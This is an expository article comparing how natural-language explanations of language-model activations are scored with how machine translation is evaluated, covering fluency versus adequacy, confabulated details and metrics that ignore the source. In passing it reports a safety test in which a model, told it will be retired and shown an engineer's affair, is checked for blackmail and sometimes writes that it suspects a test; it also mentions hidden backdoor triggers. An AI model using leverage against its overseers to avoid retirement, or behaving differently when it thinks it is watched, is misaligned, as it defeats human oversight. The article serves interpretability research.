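# Why fluent explanations of model internals can score well while being inadequate

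## Explanations of activations, and what translation evaluation has to do with them

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce the next token. At every layer and token position, the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. An activation carries some of the information the model has computed about the text so far and what may come next, but people can't interpret it just by looking at the numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the interest in it comes from concerns about safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on a model's outward behaviour do not hold up against failures such as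 deception.

Several methods now describe the content of activations in ordinary English. An explanation here is a natural-language text about what an activation or feature represents, and the target model is the model whose internals it describes. These methods can produce thousands of explanations, so researchers mostly score them with other programs instead of checking each one by hand. An explanation can read well and score well but still be wrong about the activation or feature it describes. People who evaluate machine translation have dealt with a similar problem for decades and have a vocabulary for it.

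### Labels for features, descriptions of activations

A feature is a neuron, or a learned direction in the space of activations, that responds to some recurring kind of content. An activation with four thousand numbers is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed way of weighting the numbers. The feature fires on a token when the activation there has a large component in that direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* how researchers find such directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from only a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The training doesn't require the directions to mean anything to a person. A person or another language model later looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a short label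 for what they have in common, such as "legal citations" or "apologies". The usual test of a label is whether it helps to predict where the feature fires.

The other kind of explanation describes a particular activation, or a handful of them, in free text. A verbalizer, which is a language model that takes activations as input, writes the explanation. The researcher inserts the activation where the verbalizer would otherwise process a word, adds a prompt, and lets the model continue. *Patchscopes* (2024), by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, covers the simplest arrangement, in which the verbalizer is a copy of the target model with no further training. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, which is open-ended question answering about activations. They train a verbalizer on examples whose answers they already know, for instance because an instruction in the conversation told the assistant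 to talk like a pirate. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions and a task of predicting neighbouring tokens. They wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about an activation, and they call such a model an activation oracle.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer, which writes the explanation, together with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. In one example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the explanation of the activation at the line break, before the model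 had written any of the second line. The explanation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended its rhyme with "rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call such an invention a confabulation, and nothing in the explanation's wording distinguishes it from the part about the rabbit.

### Adequacy and fluency

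Translation evaluation separates two qualities that a casual reader runs together. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, define adequacy as the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source, and fluency as whether the output is grammatical, natural and acceptable in the language it is written in. Take a German sentence from an imaginary tenancy agreement: *Der Vermieter muss die Kaution nicht vor dem Auszug zurückzahlen.* It means that the landlord does not have to pay back the deposit before the tenant moves out. Here are two attempts at it:

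- "The landlord must not repay the deposit before the tenant moves out."
- "The landlord has not the duty, the deposit before the moving-out back to pay."

The smooth version is wrong. German *muss nicht* looks like "must not" but means "need not", so the smooth version prohibits something that the source says is optional. The clumsy version is right, though no native speaker would write it. A reader who knows no German would choose the smooth version and could not find the mistake by rereading it, because nothing is wrong with the English sentence itself. A reader can judge fluency from the output alone, but adequacy is a relation between the output and the source, so judging it requires consulting both. Gain and colleagues list other ways a perfectly fluent translation can fail: it may omit content, reverse a relation, change a name, add something, or settle an ambiguity that the source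 leaves open.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) traces the distinction between adequacy and fluency back at least to a 1994 paper by White and colleagues, and adds that later practice largely combined the two into one error penalty. A single penalty hides the tradeoff between them, since improving one can worsen the other. Also, if the translation systems being compared differ mostly in fluency, the overall ranking will mostly reflect fluency, and automatic metrics that are sensitive to fluency will look like the best metrics. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found the opposite bias, towards adequacy, in recent translation test sets, again because of the mix of systems included. So even in translation, where people can read the source, a single quality score needs to be checked for which quality it mostly reflects.

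### Where the comparison holds

Interpretability researchers reach for the image of translation themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the NLA as a tool that translates vectors into natural language, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, introduce verbalizers in the same terms. Set out in full, the correspondence looks like this:

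| Translation | Explaining activations |
|---|---|
| Source sentence | Activation |
| Translator | Verbalizer |
| Translation | Explanation |
| Translation metric | Automatic score |
| Reference translation | No counterpart |
| Bilingual judge | No counterpart |

The analogy to translation is looser for feature labels. A label summarizes how one direction behaves across many texts, so it is more like a dictionary entry than a translated sentence.

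The reasoning about evidence carries over best from translation evaluation. Someone who sees only an explanation can judge how fluent it is, and perhaps how believable, but not how adequate. A score computed from the explanation alone can't measure adequacy either, however closely it agrees with readers' opinions. Both points apply whether or not the source is in a human language.

### Where it breaks down

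The two empty cells in the table matter a great deal because someone who reads both languages can settle a dispute about a translation, but nobody can read activations. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that nobody can directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate, since nobody knows what the activation encodes. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) connects this difficulty to the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is finding out what a model knows when only the model has access to that knowledge. Denamganaï argues that any experiment that labels an explanation true or false of an activation either solves that problem or assumes it away.

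Translation researchers decide which automatic metric to trust by having experts mark the errors in a set of translations, then choosing the metric that best reproduces the experts' ranking. Explanations of activations have no such experts, so researchers can't validate an adequacy score this way, except in special cases where they planted the content themselves or have strong reason to expect it.

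Losing references matters less, because they were never a perfect standard. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A human translator working into some languages may have to choose, or may choose out of habit. A metric that compares other translations with that reference will then give a lower score to a different choice, even though the source allows it. Still, a reference comes from someone who understood the source. The closest equivalent for activations is the material that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to start off their NLAs. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 a piece of text and asked it what a language model reading that text must be "thinking about". Claude made informed guesses from the text without seeing the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that these answers bring in unknown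 biases.

An activation may also hold content that can't be put into words. In translation, the source sentence is already language, so it can usually be translated, even if the result is long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on implanted behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations. The researchers call this worry speculative and report that it doesn't seem to have hampered their own audits. Still, it means that even the best possible explanation of an activation might be incomplete by an unknown amount, which makes it hard to score omissions fairly.

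Evaluators can't read the source activation, so most ask a judge whether the explanation fits the text that the target model was processing. This is practical and often informative, but the text is only a stand-in for the activation, so the judge can reject an accurate explanation or accept an inaccurate one.

The input text can contain information that the activation lacks. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted linear probes, which are simple decoders for a given piece of information, to activations from one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on ordinary web text. After correction for chance, a probe at a single position recovered the gist of the input about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the facts may still have been present. But the results suggest that when an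 explanation omits a name or a date, the activation may not have contained it, and that a correct name may be a guess.

The activation can also contain information that the text lacks. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The word did not appear in the prompts, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A judge who compared the oracle's answers only with the prompts would have marked every correct one as an invention.

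### Three questions a score may answer

Evaluating an explanation therefore requires asking separately whether each claim is true of the input, whether the activation encodes it, and whether the model uses it to produce its output. These questions call for different evidence.

An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues from 2025, which Šekrst and Geld retell, keeps them apart nicely. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered Austin. Suppose an explanation of some activation along the way contains these claims:

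- The text mentions Dallas. Anyone can confirm this by reading the prompt.
- The activation represents Texas. The prompt never names Texas, so reading it cannot settle the matter, and the evidence has to come from the activation.
- The model reaches Austin by way of Texas. For this the researchers had to intervene. They suppressed the feature for Texas, put one for California in its place, and the model answered Sacramento.

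Šekrst and Geld caution that the features in this experiment belonged to a substitute model trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. The changed answer, however, came from the original model.

Denamganaï gives the distinction between input and activation an exact form. Write π for one forward pass, meaning one complete run of the model over an input, and h for the activation it produces. Let A_proc(π) be the set of all claims that are true of that run, including claims about what the model computes or plans. Within it lies A_input(π), the claims that the conversation alone settles. The claims that the activation settles are

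A_h(h) = ⋂ { A_proc(π′) : π′ produces h }.

An activation settles a claim only if the claim holds for every run that could have produced that activation. If a prompt dated Tuesday and a prompt dated Friday produced the same activation, it would not settle which day the prompt gave, even if both prompts stated the day plainly. This standard is stricter than the one most experimenters use. A probe that reads the day correctly four times out of five shows that the activation carries information about the day, even if the activation does not settle which day it is. "Encoded" usually has this looser meaning of recoverable information.

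A model may carry information through a layer without ever using it again. A verbalizer that reports this information describes the activation correctly but doesn't explain the model's output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which a verbalizer recovers the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text, as any competent reader could. The answer may be correct, and may even depend on the activation, but it need not reveal anything about the target model's own processing. Li and colleagues call information "privileged" if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model, and they ask whether existing verbalizers provide any.

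Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from words that blur these questions. The most important is "faithfulness", the field's nearest equivalent of adequacy. Broadly, an explanation is faithful when its claims are true of the model's internals and not merely believable. Šekrst and Geld are concerned with use, so for them a faithful explanation gives a state the role it actually plays in producing the output. Dingeto asks instead whether each claim is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly excludes what the model computes downstream. An explanation could therefore pass Dingeto's test and fail Šekrst and Geld's. "Plausible" causes similar confusion. In everyday English it describes something a person would believe without checking, but Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, use it for claims that are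 true of the input text. They avoid "true" because it might suggest accuracy about the underlying computation, for which they have no ground truth. "Supported" is a less ambiguous term for a claim that the input text states or entails.

The questions also differ in how useful their answers are. Whether the text mentions Dallas is the easiest to check and the least useful to know, since whoever is checking already has the text. Someone auditing a model for hidden aims wants to know things that could be answered from the activation, such as what the model intends, and Denamganaï points out that claims about these can't be checked against the transcript.

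## How fluent wording hides lost meaning from the reader

A reader who doesn't know the source language can see that a translation is ungrammatical, but can only guess whether it is wrong. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) defines believability as how likely such a reader thinks it is that the translation means the same as the source. This is a prediction of adequacy, based partly on the text's grammar and partly on whether its content seems reasonable. People act on the prediction whether or not it is right. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" post as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him without first asking an Arabic speaker.

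To find out how far the prediction depends on fluency, the researchers had 63 professional translators rate machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. The translators rated fluency and believability from the English alone, then rated adequacy after seeing the source as well. Believability correlated at 0.94 with fluency and 0.73 with adequacy, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. When segments with above-average scores are counted as fluent or believable, the translators believed 93% of the fluent segments and 10% of the others. Rating fluency and believability in the same sitting may have made the two scores somewhat more alike, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

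In the same data, fluency correlated with adequacy at 0.69, so a reader who trusts fluent sentences will be right more often than not. But about 22% of the inadequate translations were still believable.

Readers can use common sense to catch some errors in grammatical sentences. The translators rated "we need a human body. we should eat it" as fluent but did not believe it. They also disbelieved "I am the emperor of orange", although it was an adequate translation. Common sense is less helpful for judging explanations of activations, because few people have firm expectations about what activations contain. A strange explanation may also be correct, and may be just what a safety researcher is looking for.

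### Four ways to lose meaning

Omission is probably the hardest error to notice, because the text that remains can be flawless. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reproduces several German translations of a passage about the organisation Ashanti Development. The English passage ends with a sentence about communities gaining the knowledge to support their own development. One German translation omits that sentence, and human annotators gave that translation 25 out of 25 for fluency and 19 for accuracy.

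Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found what looks like an omission in NLA explanations from a safety test of Claude Opus 4.6. In the test, which checks whether the model will resort to blackmail, the model learns that an engineer is going to retire it and that the engineer is having an affair. In some transcripts the model wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA explanations of activations right next to those words did not mention this suspicion. These activations may not have carried the suspicion, in which case the explanations omitted nothing.

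An addition is content with no basis in the source. In one of the TED talks, a film-maker whose negatives burned in a fire mentions that the negative of one film, "Sputnik", was downtown and wasn't touched. A machine translation that the raters found believable reduces this to "'putnik' was an interactive film." Nothing in the original is interactive, and the translation also omits that the film survived. The white jacket in the NLA explanation of the carrot couplet is the same kind of addition.

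A distortion keeps some of the material but changes what the text claims. The Spanish sentence *Había varias pantallas chicas* means that there were several small screens. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed people the translation "There were several girls in glasses", which takes *chicas* to mean "girls" instead of "small". Changing one word can similarly distort an explanation of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user request for an odd one, and the NLA explanations mentioned the reward for even numbers. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty". The edited claim, that even numbers are penalized, is as fluent as the original. When the researchers used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers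 more often, so the change in meaning was not trivial.

Unjustified disambiguation means settling something that the source leaves open, as a translator might with the sentence about Ravi and Mohan. Gain and colleagues want evaluators to object only where the translator could have stayed neutral. Where the target language forces a choice, they want evaluators to accept any choice that the source allows. For instance, a Spanish translator of "my friend" normally has to write *amigo* or *amiga*, even if the English doesn't reveal the friend's sex.

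Many explanations of activations can be faulted for including unsupported details, because English rarely requires anyone to be specific. One NLA explanation of a text about Korean historical records names the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle that the text doesn't refer to. "A Korean chronicle" would also have been good English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text hold up more often than claims about specific details, so the details that make an explanation vivid most need checking. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased with training, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate.

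### How people respond to fluent errors

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports a small survey of users' trust in machine translation, the first study of the subject that its authors knew of. They analysed responses from 89 adults in the United States, who each read five machine-translated news passages. For each passage, respondents rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and rated both again. Everyone saw good translations of the first three passages and the last. The fourth translation was good for 29 people, disfluent for 32, and misleading (fluent but different in meaning from the original) for 28.

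Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent passage and recovered with the next good one. After the misleading passage it fell by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.18). Even trust in the misleading passage itself barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.11, when respondents saw the human translation. The researchers had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust the most, since respondents would discover that they had believed something false.

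This survey was a pilot with several weaknesses. It used only one example of each type of error, and the disfluent passage was so garbled that half of the otherwise attentive respondents failed a simple comprehension question about it. Of the group that saw the misleading passage, 57% already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of the group that saw the disfluent one. The researchers also didn't check whether respondents understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that it contradicted what they had just read. The survey suggests how people react to bad grammar, but it can't show that errors of meaning have no effect on trust.

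Around that time, translation was moving from statistical systems, which assemble sentences from phrases seen in training, to neural networks, which produce smoother text. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) tested whether neural systems were more prone to fluent errors. They built 36 systems, covering both approaches, six languages and three choices of training data, and used each to translate the same TED talks into English. A program flagged translated sentences that scored high for fluency but low for similarity to the reference translation. The neural systems produced more of these sentences than statistical systems of similar quality, especially when their training data didn't match the talks. For example, one Chinese sentence says that crow parents also teach their children skills of this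 kind. A neural system without suitable training data translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

Still, the program flagged less than 2% of any system's output. This figure is a share of all output, whereas the 22% from the believability study, which used some of the same neural systems, is a share of only the translations that human raters judged inadequate. The researchers set the program's threshold for inadequacy by pairing unrelated sentences, so it detects a near-total loss of meaning. A translation with "must not" in place of "need not" would probably pass as adequate. Both figures describe systems that are now old, but the difference between them is still relevant because an automatic filter that catches the wild inventions can leave most of the believable errors in place.

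Xiao and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of readers, with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a Spanish message with an English translation, judged whether the translation seemed right, picked which of two photographs matched the message, and then learned whether they had picked correctly. The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. In the two middle rounds, one group saw fluency errors, another saw adequacy errors that didn't affect the choice of photograph, and a third saw adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong photograph.

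The 36 participants who knew Spanish well noticed errors of every type, and the misleading translations did not hurt their choices. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but missed the adequacy errors, and they made worse choices when the translation was misleading. Both results are what one would expect if people judge translations by their surface, but the 63 participants who knew no Spanish noticed neither type of error. They accepted sentences such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", although native English speakers had spotted the fluency errors when the researchers tested the materials beforehand.

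So smoothness can't be the only reason people rely on a translation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language often rely on a translation because they have no strategy for assessing it, not because they are confident it is right. Some of them may also have attributed an odd English phrase to the Spanish on the screen, which they couldn't read. The categories also overlap somewhat, since "bros" for "books" is both a wrong word and a clumsy one.

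Participants did become slightly less willing to use the translator again when they found out that an adequacy error had led them to a wrong answer (an average of 2.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 after adequacy errors without consequences). Those who lost points this way also reported comparing the English with the Spanish more often, which didn't help the ones who couldn't read Spanish. People who read explanations of activations are like the participants who couldn't read Spanish, because seeing the activation next to the explanation wouldn't help them. They also seldom get the feedback that participants got after every round.

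### Why fluency looks like a better guide than it is

Translators often describe accuracy and fluency as competing goals, yet people who rate translations tend to give the two similar scores. Lim and colleagues show that both observations can be true. Accurate translations tend to be fluent across a whole collection of sentences, but among translations of the same sentence, the more accurate ones tend to be less fluent. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

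One example is the translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" into German. A version with *gab* ("gave") received 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy, because "gave" is less exact than "issued". A version with *stellte ... aus* received 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency, because its verb is right but in a tense that Germans typically keep for formal writing.

Probability theory gives a reason to expect the tradeoff. Let x be the source sentence and y a translation of it. As a measure of accuracy, Lim and colleagues take p(x|y), the probability of getting the source back from the translation. As a measure of fluency they take p(y), the probability of the translation as a sentence in its own language. By Bayes' theorem,

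log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

For a given source sentence, p(x) is fixed. A competent translator considers only good candidates, so p(y|x) is close to its maximum and roughly the same for all of them. The right-hand side is then nearly constant, and any gain in one term on the left means a loss in the other. The right-hand side can differ between source sentences, so both terms on the left can rise or fall together. Sentence length probably explains some of this shared movement, because long sentences have low probabilities on both measures.

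Human ratings also show the tradeoff. In a collection of 11,219 source segments from translation competitions, each with about ten translations, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated within most segments but positively correlated (0.392) across the collection. In a smaller collection of translations by people learning to translate, the correlation was again negative within most segments, but there was no positive correlation overall. Lim and colleagues suspect this is because so many of the learners' sentences received full marks. Human ratings therefore support the tradeoff within a segment more firmly than the positive correlation across segments.

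Applied to explanations, the paradox can mislead anyone who uses fluency to choose between them. Suppose that a researcher has three explanations for each of three activations, and that someone who somehow knew the truth had scored them out of ten. Each cell gives adequacy first and fluency second:

| Activation | Clumsy explanation | Middling explanation | Polished explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
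| Easy to explain | 9, 7 | 8, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Harder | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Hardest | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Adequacy and fluency have a correlation of 0.8 across all nine explanations, but −1 within each row. The pooled correlation is high only because some activations are easier to explain than others, which doesn't help in choosing between explanations of the same activation. A researcher who saw only the pooled correlation might reasonably use fluency as an easy substitute for adequacy. Choosing the most fluent explanation of each activation gives an average adequacy of 4, compared with 5 for choosing at random and 6 for choosing the least fluent.

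These numbers are deliberately extreme, and Lim and colleagues studied only translations, so the tradeoff may be weaker or absent for explanations. Even so, a researcher testing whether a score tracks adequacy should compare explanations of the same activation, because this takes little effort and cancels out differences in difficulty.

An experiment by Denamganaï shows that a score for explanations can look almost perfect in one comparison and much weaker in another. The experiment scored explanations by how well a reconstructor could rebuild the activation from them, so its results are not direct evidence about human readers. The true explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent explanations of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

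### Questions that supply their own answers

A fluent invention can be more convincing when it is presented as the answer to a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them, among other things, why an assistant had answered a prompt in a certain way. When one such prompt concerned bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently claimed that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is a memorable brand name. The answer gave a reason, as the question required, but it had nothing to do with the prompt.

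The researchers argue that a question gives an oracle a cue to confabulate around. They give an NLA's claims more weight because it receives the same general instruction for every activation and so has no such cue. In one case they investigated, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have answered yes simply because that was plausible.

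The argument depends on how much more often a claim appears when it is true than when it is false. Suppose an oracle, asked about Russian, answers yes 90% of the time when the activation encodes it and 45% of the time when it doesn't. A yes then doubles the odds that the activation encodes it. Suppose an NLA mentions Russian in 30% of the cases where the activation encodes it and 1% of the cases where it doesn't. A mention then multiplies the odds by 30, even though this NLA usually misses the fact. An unprompted explanation can therefore be good evidence for what it mentions, even if its omissions are poor evidence that something is absent.

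It is unclear how large the advantage is in practice. The researchers had the impression that the oracles' inventions were harder to interpret than the NLA's, but they did not measure this. They also acknowledge that they trained the oracles with a minimal recipe on one narrow dataset, and that rewording a question shifted the scores by around 10%. An NLA also receives cues, because its verbalizer is instructed to write four or five snippets of text about every activation, even when there is little to report. Its inventions tend to fit the theme of the input, which makes them easier to believe.

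*From Input to Output* (2026) includes a small study of how people rate explanations of model internals that they can't check. Two researchers with experience in interpretability independently rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features. One rater's pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of an automatic score on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The paper presents this as agreement between the score and human judgments of plausibility, and the result supports no stronger claim. If the raters and the score both respond to how convincing an interpretation is, they will also agree when a convincing interpretation is wrong.

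*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence from a related area, the study of chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It reports that their plausibility to people and their faithfulness by current measures need not improve together.

Agreement between people and a language model judge has similar limits. Two of the NLA researchers decided whether each of 186 explanations expressed awareness of being in an evaluation, and a model judge agreed with them 97% of the time. That is good evidence that the judge interprets explanations correctly, but it doesn't test whether the activations encode what the explanations describe.

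## Scores that hardly depend on the thing being explained

A score is evidence of adequacy only if the same output would have scored lower against a different source. Several widely used translation metrics barely meet this condition, and some can't meet it because the program that computes them never receives the source text. Researchers can check a metric by replacing the source text and scoring the same translation again. Similar checks on verbalizers suggest that some verbalizer benchmarks mostly measure reading comprehension and general knowledge.

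### Counting words shared with a reference

Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, call BLEU the most widespread translation metric of the last two decades. BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation written by a person. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The usual version takes the geometric mean of these shares for runs of one to four words:

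BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short translations. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. A word also earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, but the formula also works for one sentence.

Take the German tenancy clause from earlier, and suppose the reference is "The landlord need not repay the deposit before the tenant moves out." The two attempts at translating it score as follows:

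| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The landlord must not repay the deposit before the tenant moves out." (wrong) | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 0.77 |
| "The landlord has not the duty, the deposit before the moving-out back to pay." (right) | 7/14 | 4/13 | 2/12 | 1/11 | 0.22 |

The wrong translation scores 77% of the maximum because it differs from the reference by a single word. With another reference, the error may not lower the BLEU score at all. If the reference is "The landlord does not have to return the deposit before the tenant moves out", "need not repay" and "must not repay" both score 0.50, since the reference contains neither "need" nor "must".

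The choice of reference also affects how well BLEU agrees with human ratings. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to reword the references of an English–German test set as much as they could without changing the meaning. Human raters judged the reworded references slightly less adequate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Yet BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems agreed better with human ratings when it used the reworded references (a rank correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.88). The researchers think that ordinary references share a stiff style with some machine output, which raises that output's BLEU score.

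### Replacing the source

COMET was the first widely used metric to also take the source into account. Its neural network, trained on translations that people have rated, turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and combines them into a score. Cettolo and colleagues report that metrics of this kind agree better with human judgments than word-overlap metrics do. But such a network may still make little use of the source.

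Gain and colleagues measured how much three such metrics use the source. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions from a collection of translation accuracy challenge sets. They scored each translation three times: with its own source and reference, with the source of another example in the same language direction, and with the reference of another example. If a metric measures adequacy, a wrong source should ruin the score. A wrong reference should matter less, because the translation still matches its source.

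For German–English, COMET gave an average of 0.89 with the correct inputs, 0.85 with a wrong source and 0.43 with a wrong reference. So a translation kept almost its full score when the source was about something else entirely. Over all 14 directions the results were:

| Metric | Correct inputs | Wrong source | Wrong reference | Damage from wrong reference ÷ damage from wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
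| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 10.4 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 1.3 |

A wrong source lowered COMET's score in 98% of the examples, but only by a small amount. XCOMET-XXL, which is also trained to mark individual errors, depends on the source much more. For translations into English, a wrong reference worsened MetricX's score 1.7 times as much as a wrong source, while for translations out of English the two had about the same effect. MetricX may rely on whichever text is in English, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a text's language from the effect of its role as source or reference.

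Comparing the two replacements is fair because each leaves the translation with one matching text and one unrelated text. But the test is crude, because a metric whose score falls sharply when the source is about another subject may still give a perfect score to a translation that says "must not" instead of "need not". Gain and colleagues therefore warn against treating sensitivity to the source as a goal in itself.

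Language models that act as judges can have the same weakness. Gain and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge translations with different inputs. The model picked the better of two translation systems 89.1% of the time when given the reference and the translation, but 87.6% when also given the source. The model is old, and newer ones may compare texts across languages better. But anyone who designs a judge only to agree with existing human scores could still find that removing the source helps, as it did here.

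One remedy is to leave out the reference. Quality estimation metrics receive only the source and the translation, so a faulty reference can't affect them. For this reason, *REBEAL* (2026) uses them as a fixed baseline for measuring how far a contaminated reference moves the scores of other metrics. Even without a reference, a metric could still score the translation without using the source.

### A metric that receives only the translation

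*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) deliberately builds such a metric by training a network to predict human quality ratings from the translation alone, without the source or a reference. The paper calls it a sentinel metric because it is meant to expose faults in how researchers rank metrics. The network can learn what fluent text looks like, and perhaps that long sentences tend to contain more errors, but it cannot check the meaning, so it should rank near the bottom.

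The rankings come from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that compares metrics by how well they agree with expert ratings. When Perrella and colleagues added their sentinel to the 2023 ranking for individual segments, it came 10th of 33, with an average correlation of 0.626. COMET and another well-known metric, BLEURT-20, both had 0.622. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* that the organisers included a sentinel in the official ranking the following year. It scored 0.650, below a newer version of COMET (0.688), statistically tied with CometKiwi (0.640), which receives the source, and above BLEU (0.589), which receives a reference.

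A second sentinel received only the source, not the translation it was scoring, yet it outranked COMET on Chinese–English segments. This was possible because some sentences are harder to translate than others, and a metric that predicts difficulty will agree with human ratings across a whole test set. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same sentence, the source-only sentinel fell to the bottom and the translation-only sentinel fell from 3rd to 11th. A GPT-4-based judge that was not trained on human ratings rose from 7th to 1st. The remedy is to compare candidates for the same source, as with Simpson's paradox in explanations.

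Even then, the translation-only sentinel can do well. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) evaluated metrics on English–German translations using WMT's 2024 statistic, which measures how often a metric and the human raters agree on which of two translations of the same segment is better, or that the two are tied. The sentinel ranked 6th of 26 metrics, ahead of the newer COMET, which ranked 11th.

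Their explanation is that this statistic ignores the size of a difference. In the human scoring, a major error usually costs 5 points, most minor errors cost 1 and a minor punctuation error costs 0.1. Yet a metric that correctly identifies a missing comma gets as much credit as one that identifies a missing "not". DiIanni and Deutsch propose calculating the difference in metric scores and the difference in human scores for each pair of translations of the same segment, then correlating the two sets of differences over all segments, so that large errors count for more. The sentinel then drops to 16th, though it still beats BLEU, which comes 23rd. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that WMT used the proposed statistic for individual segments in 2026.

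The sentinel's rank shows how closely a metric can agree with human raters without looking at the source. It doesn't show that the better metrics reach their agreement the same way. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* found that current metrics generally track adequacy more closely than fluency, which would be odd if they measured only fluency. But challenge sets still reveal the expected failures, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists susceptibility to fluent but irrelevant content among the major weaknesses of current metrics.

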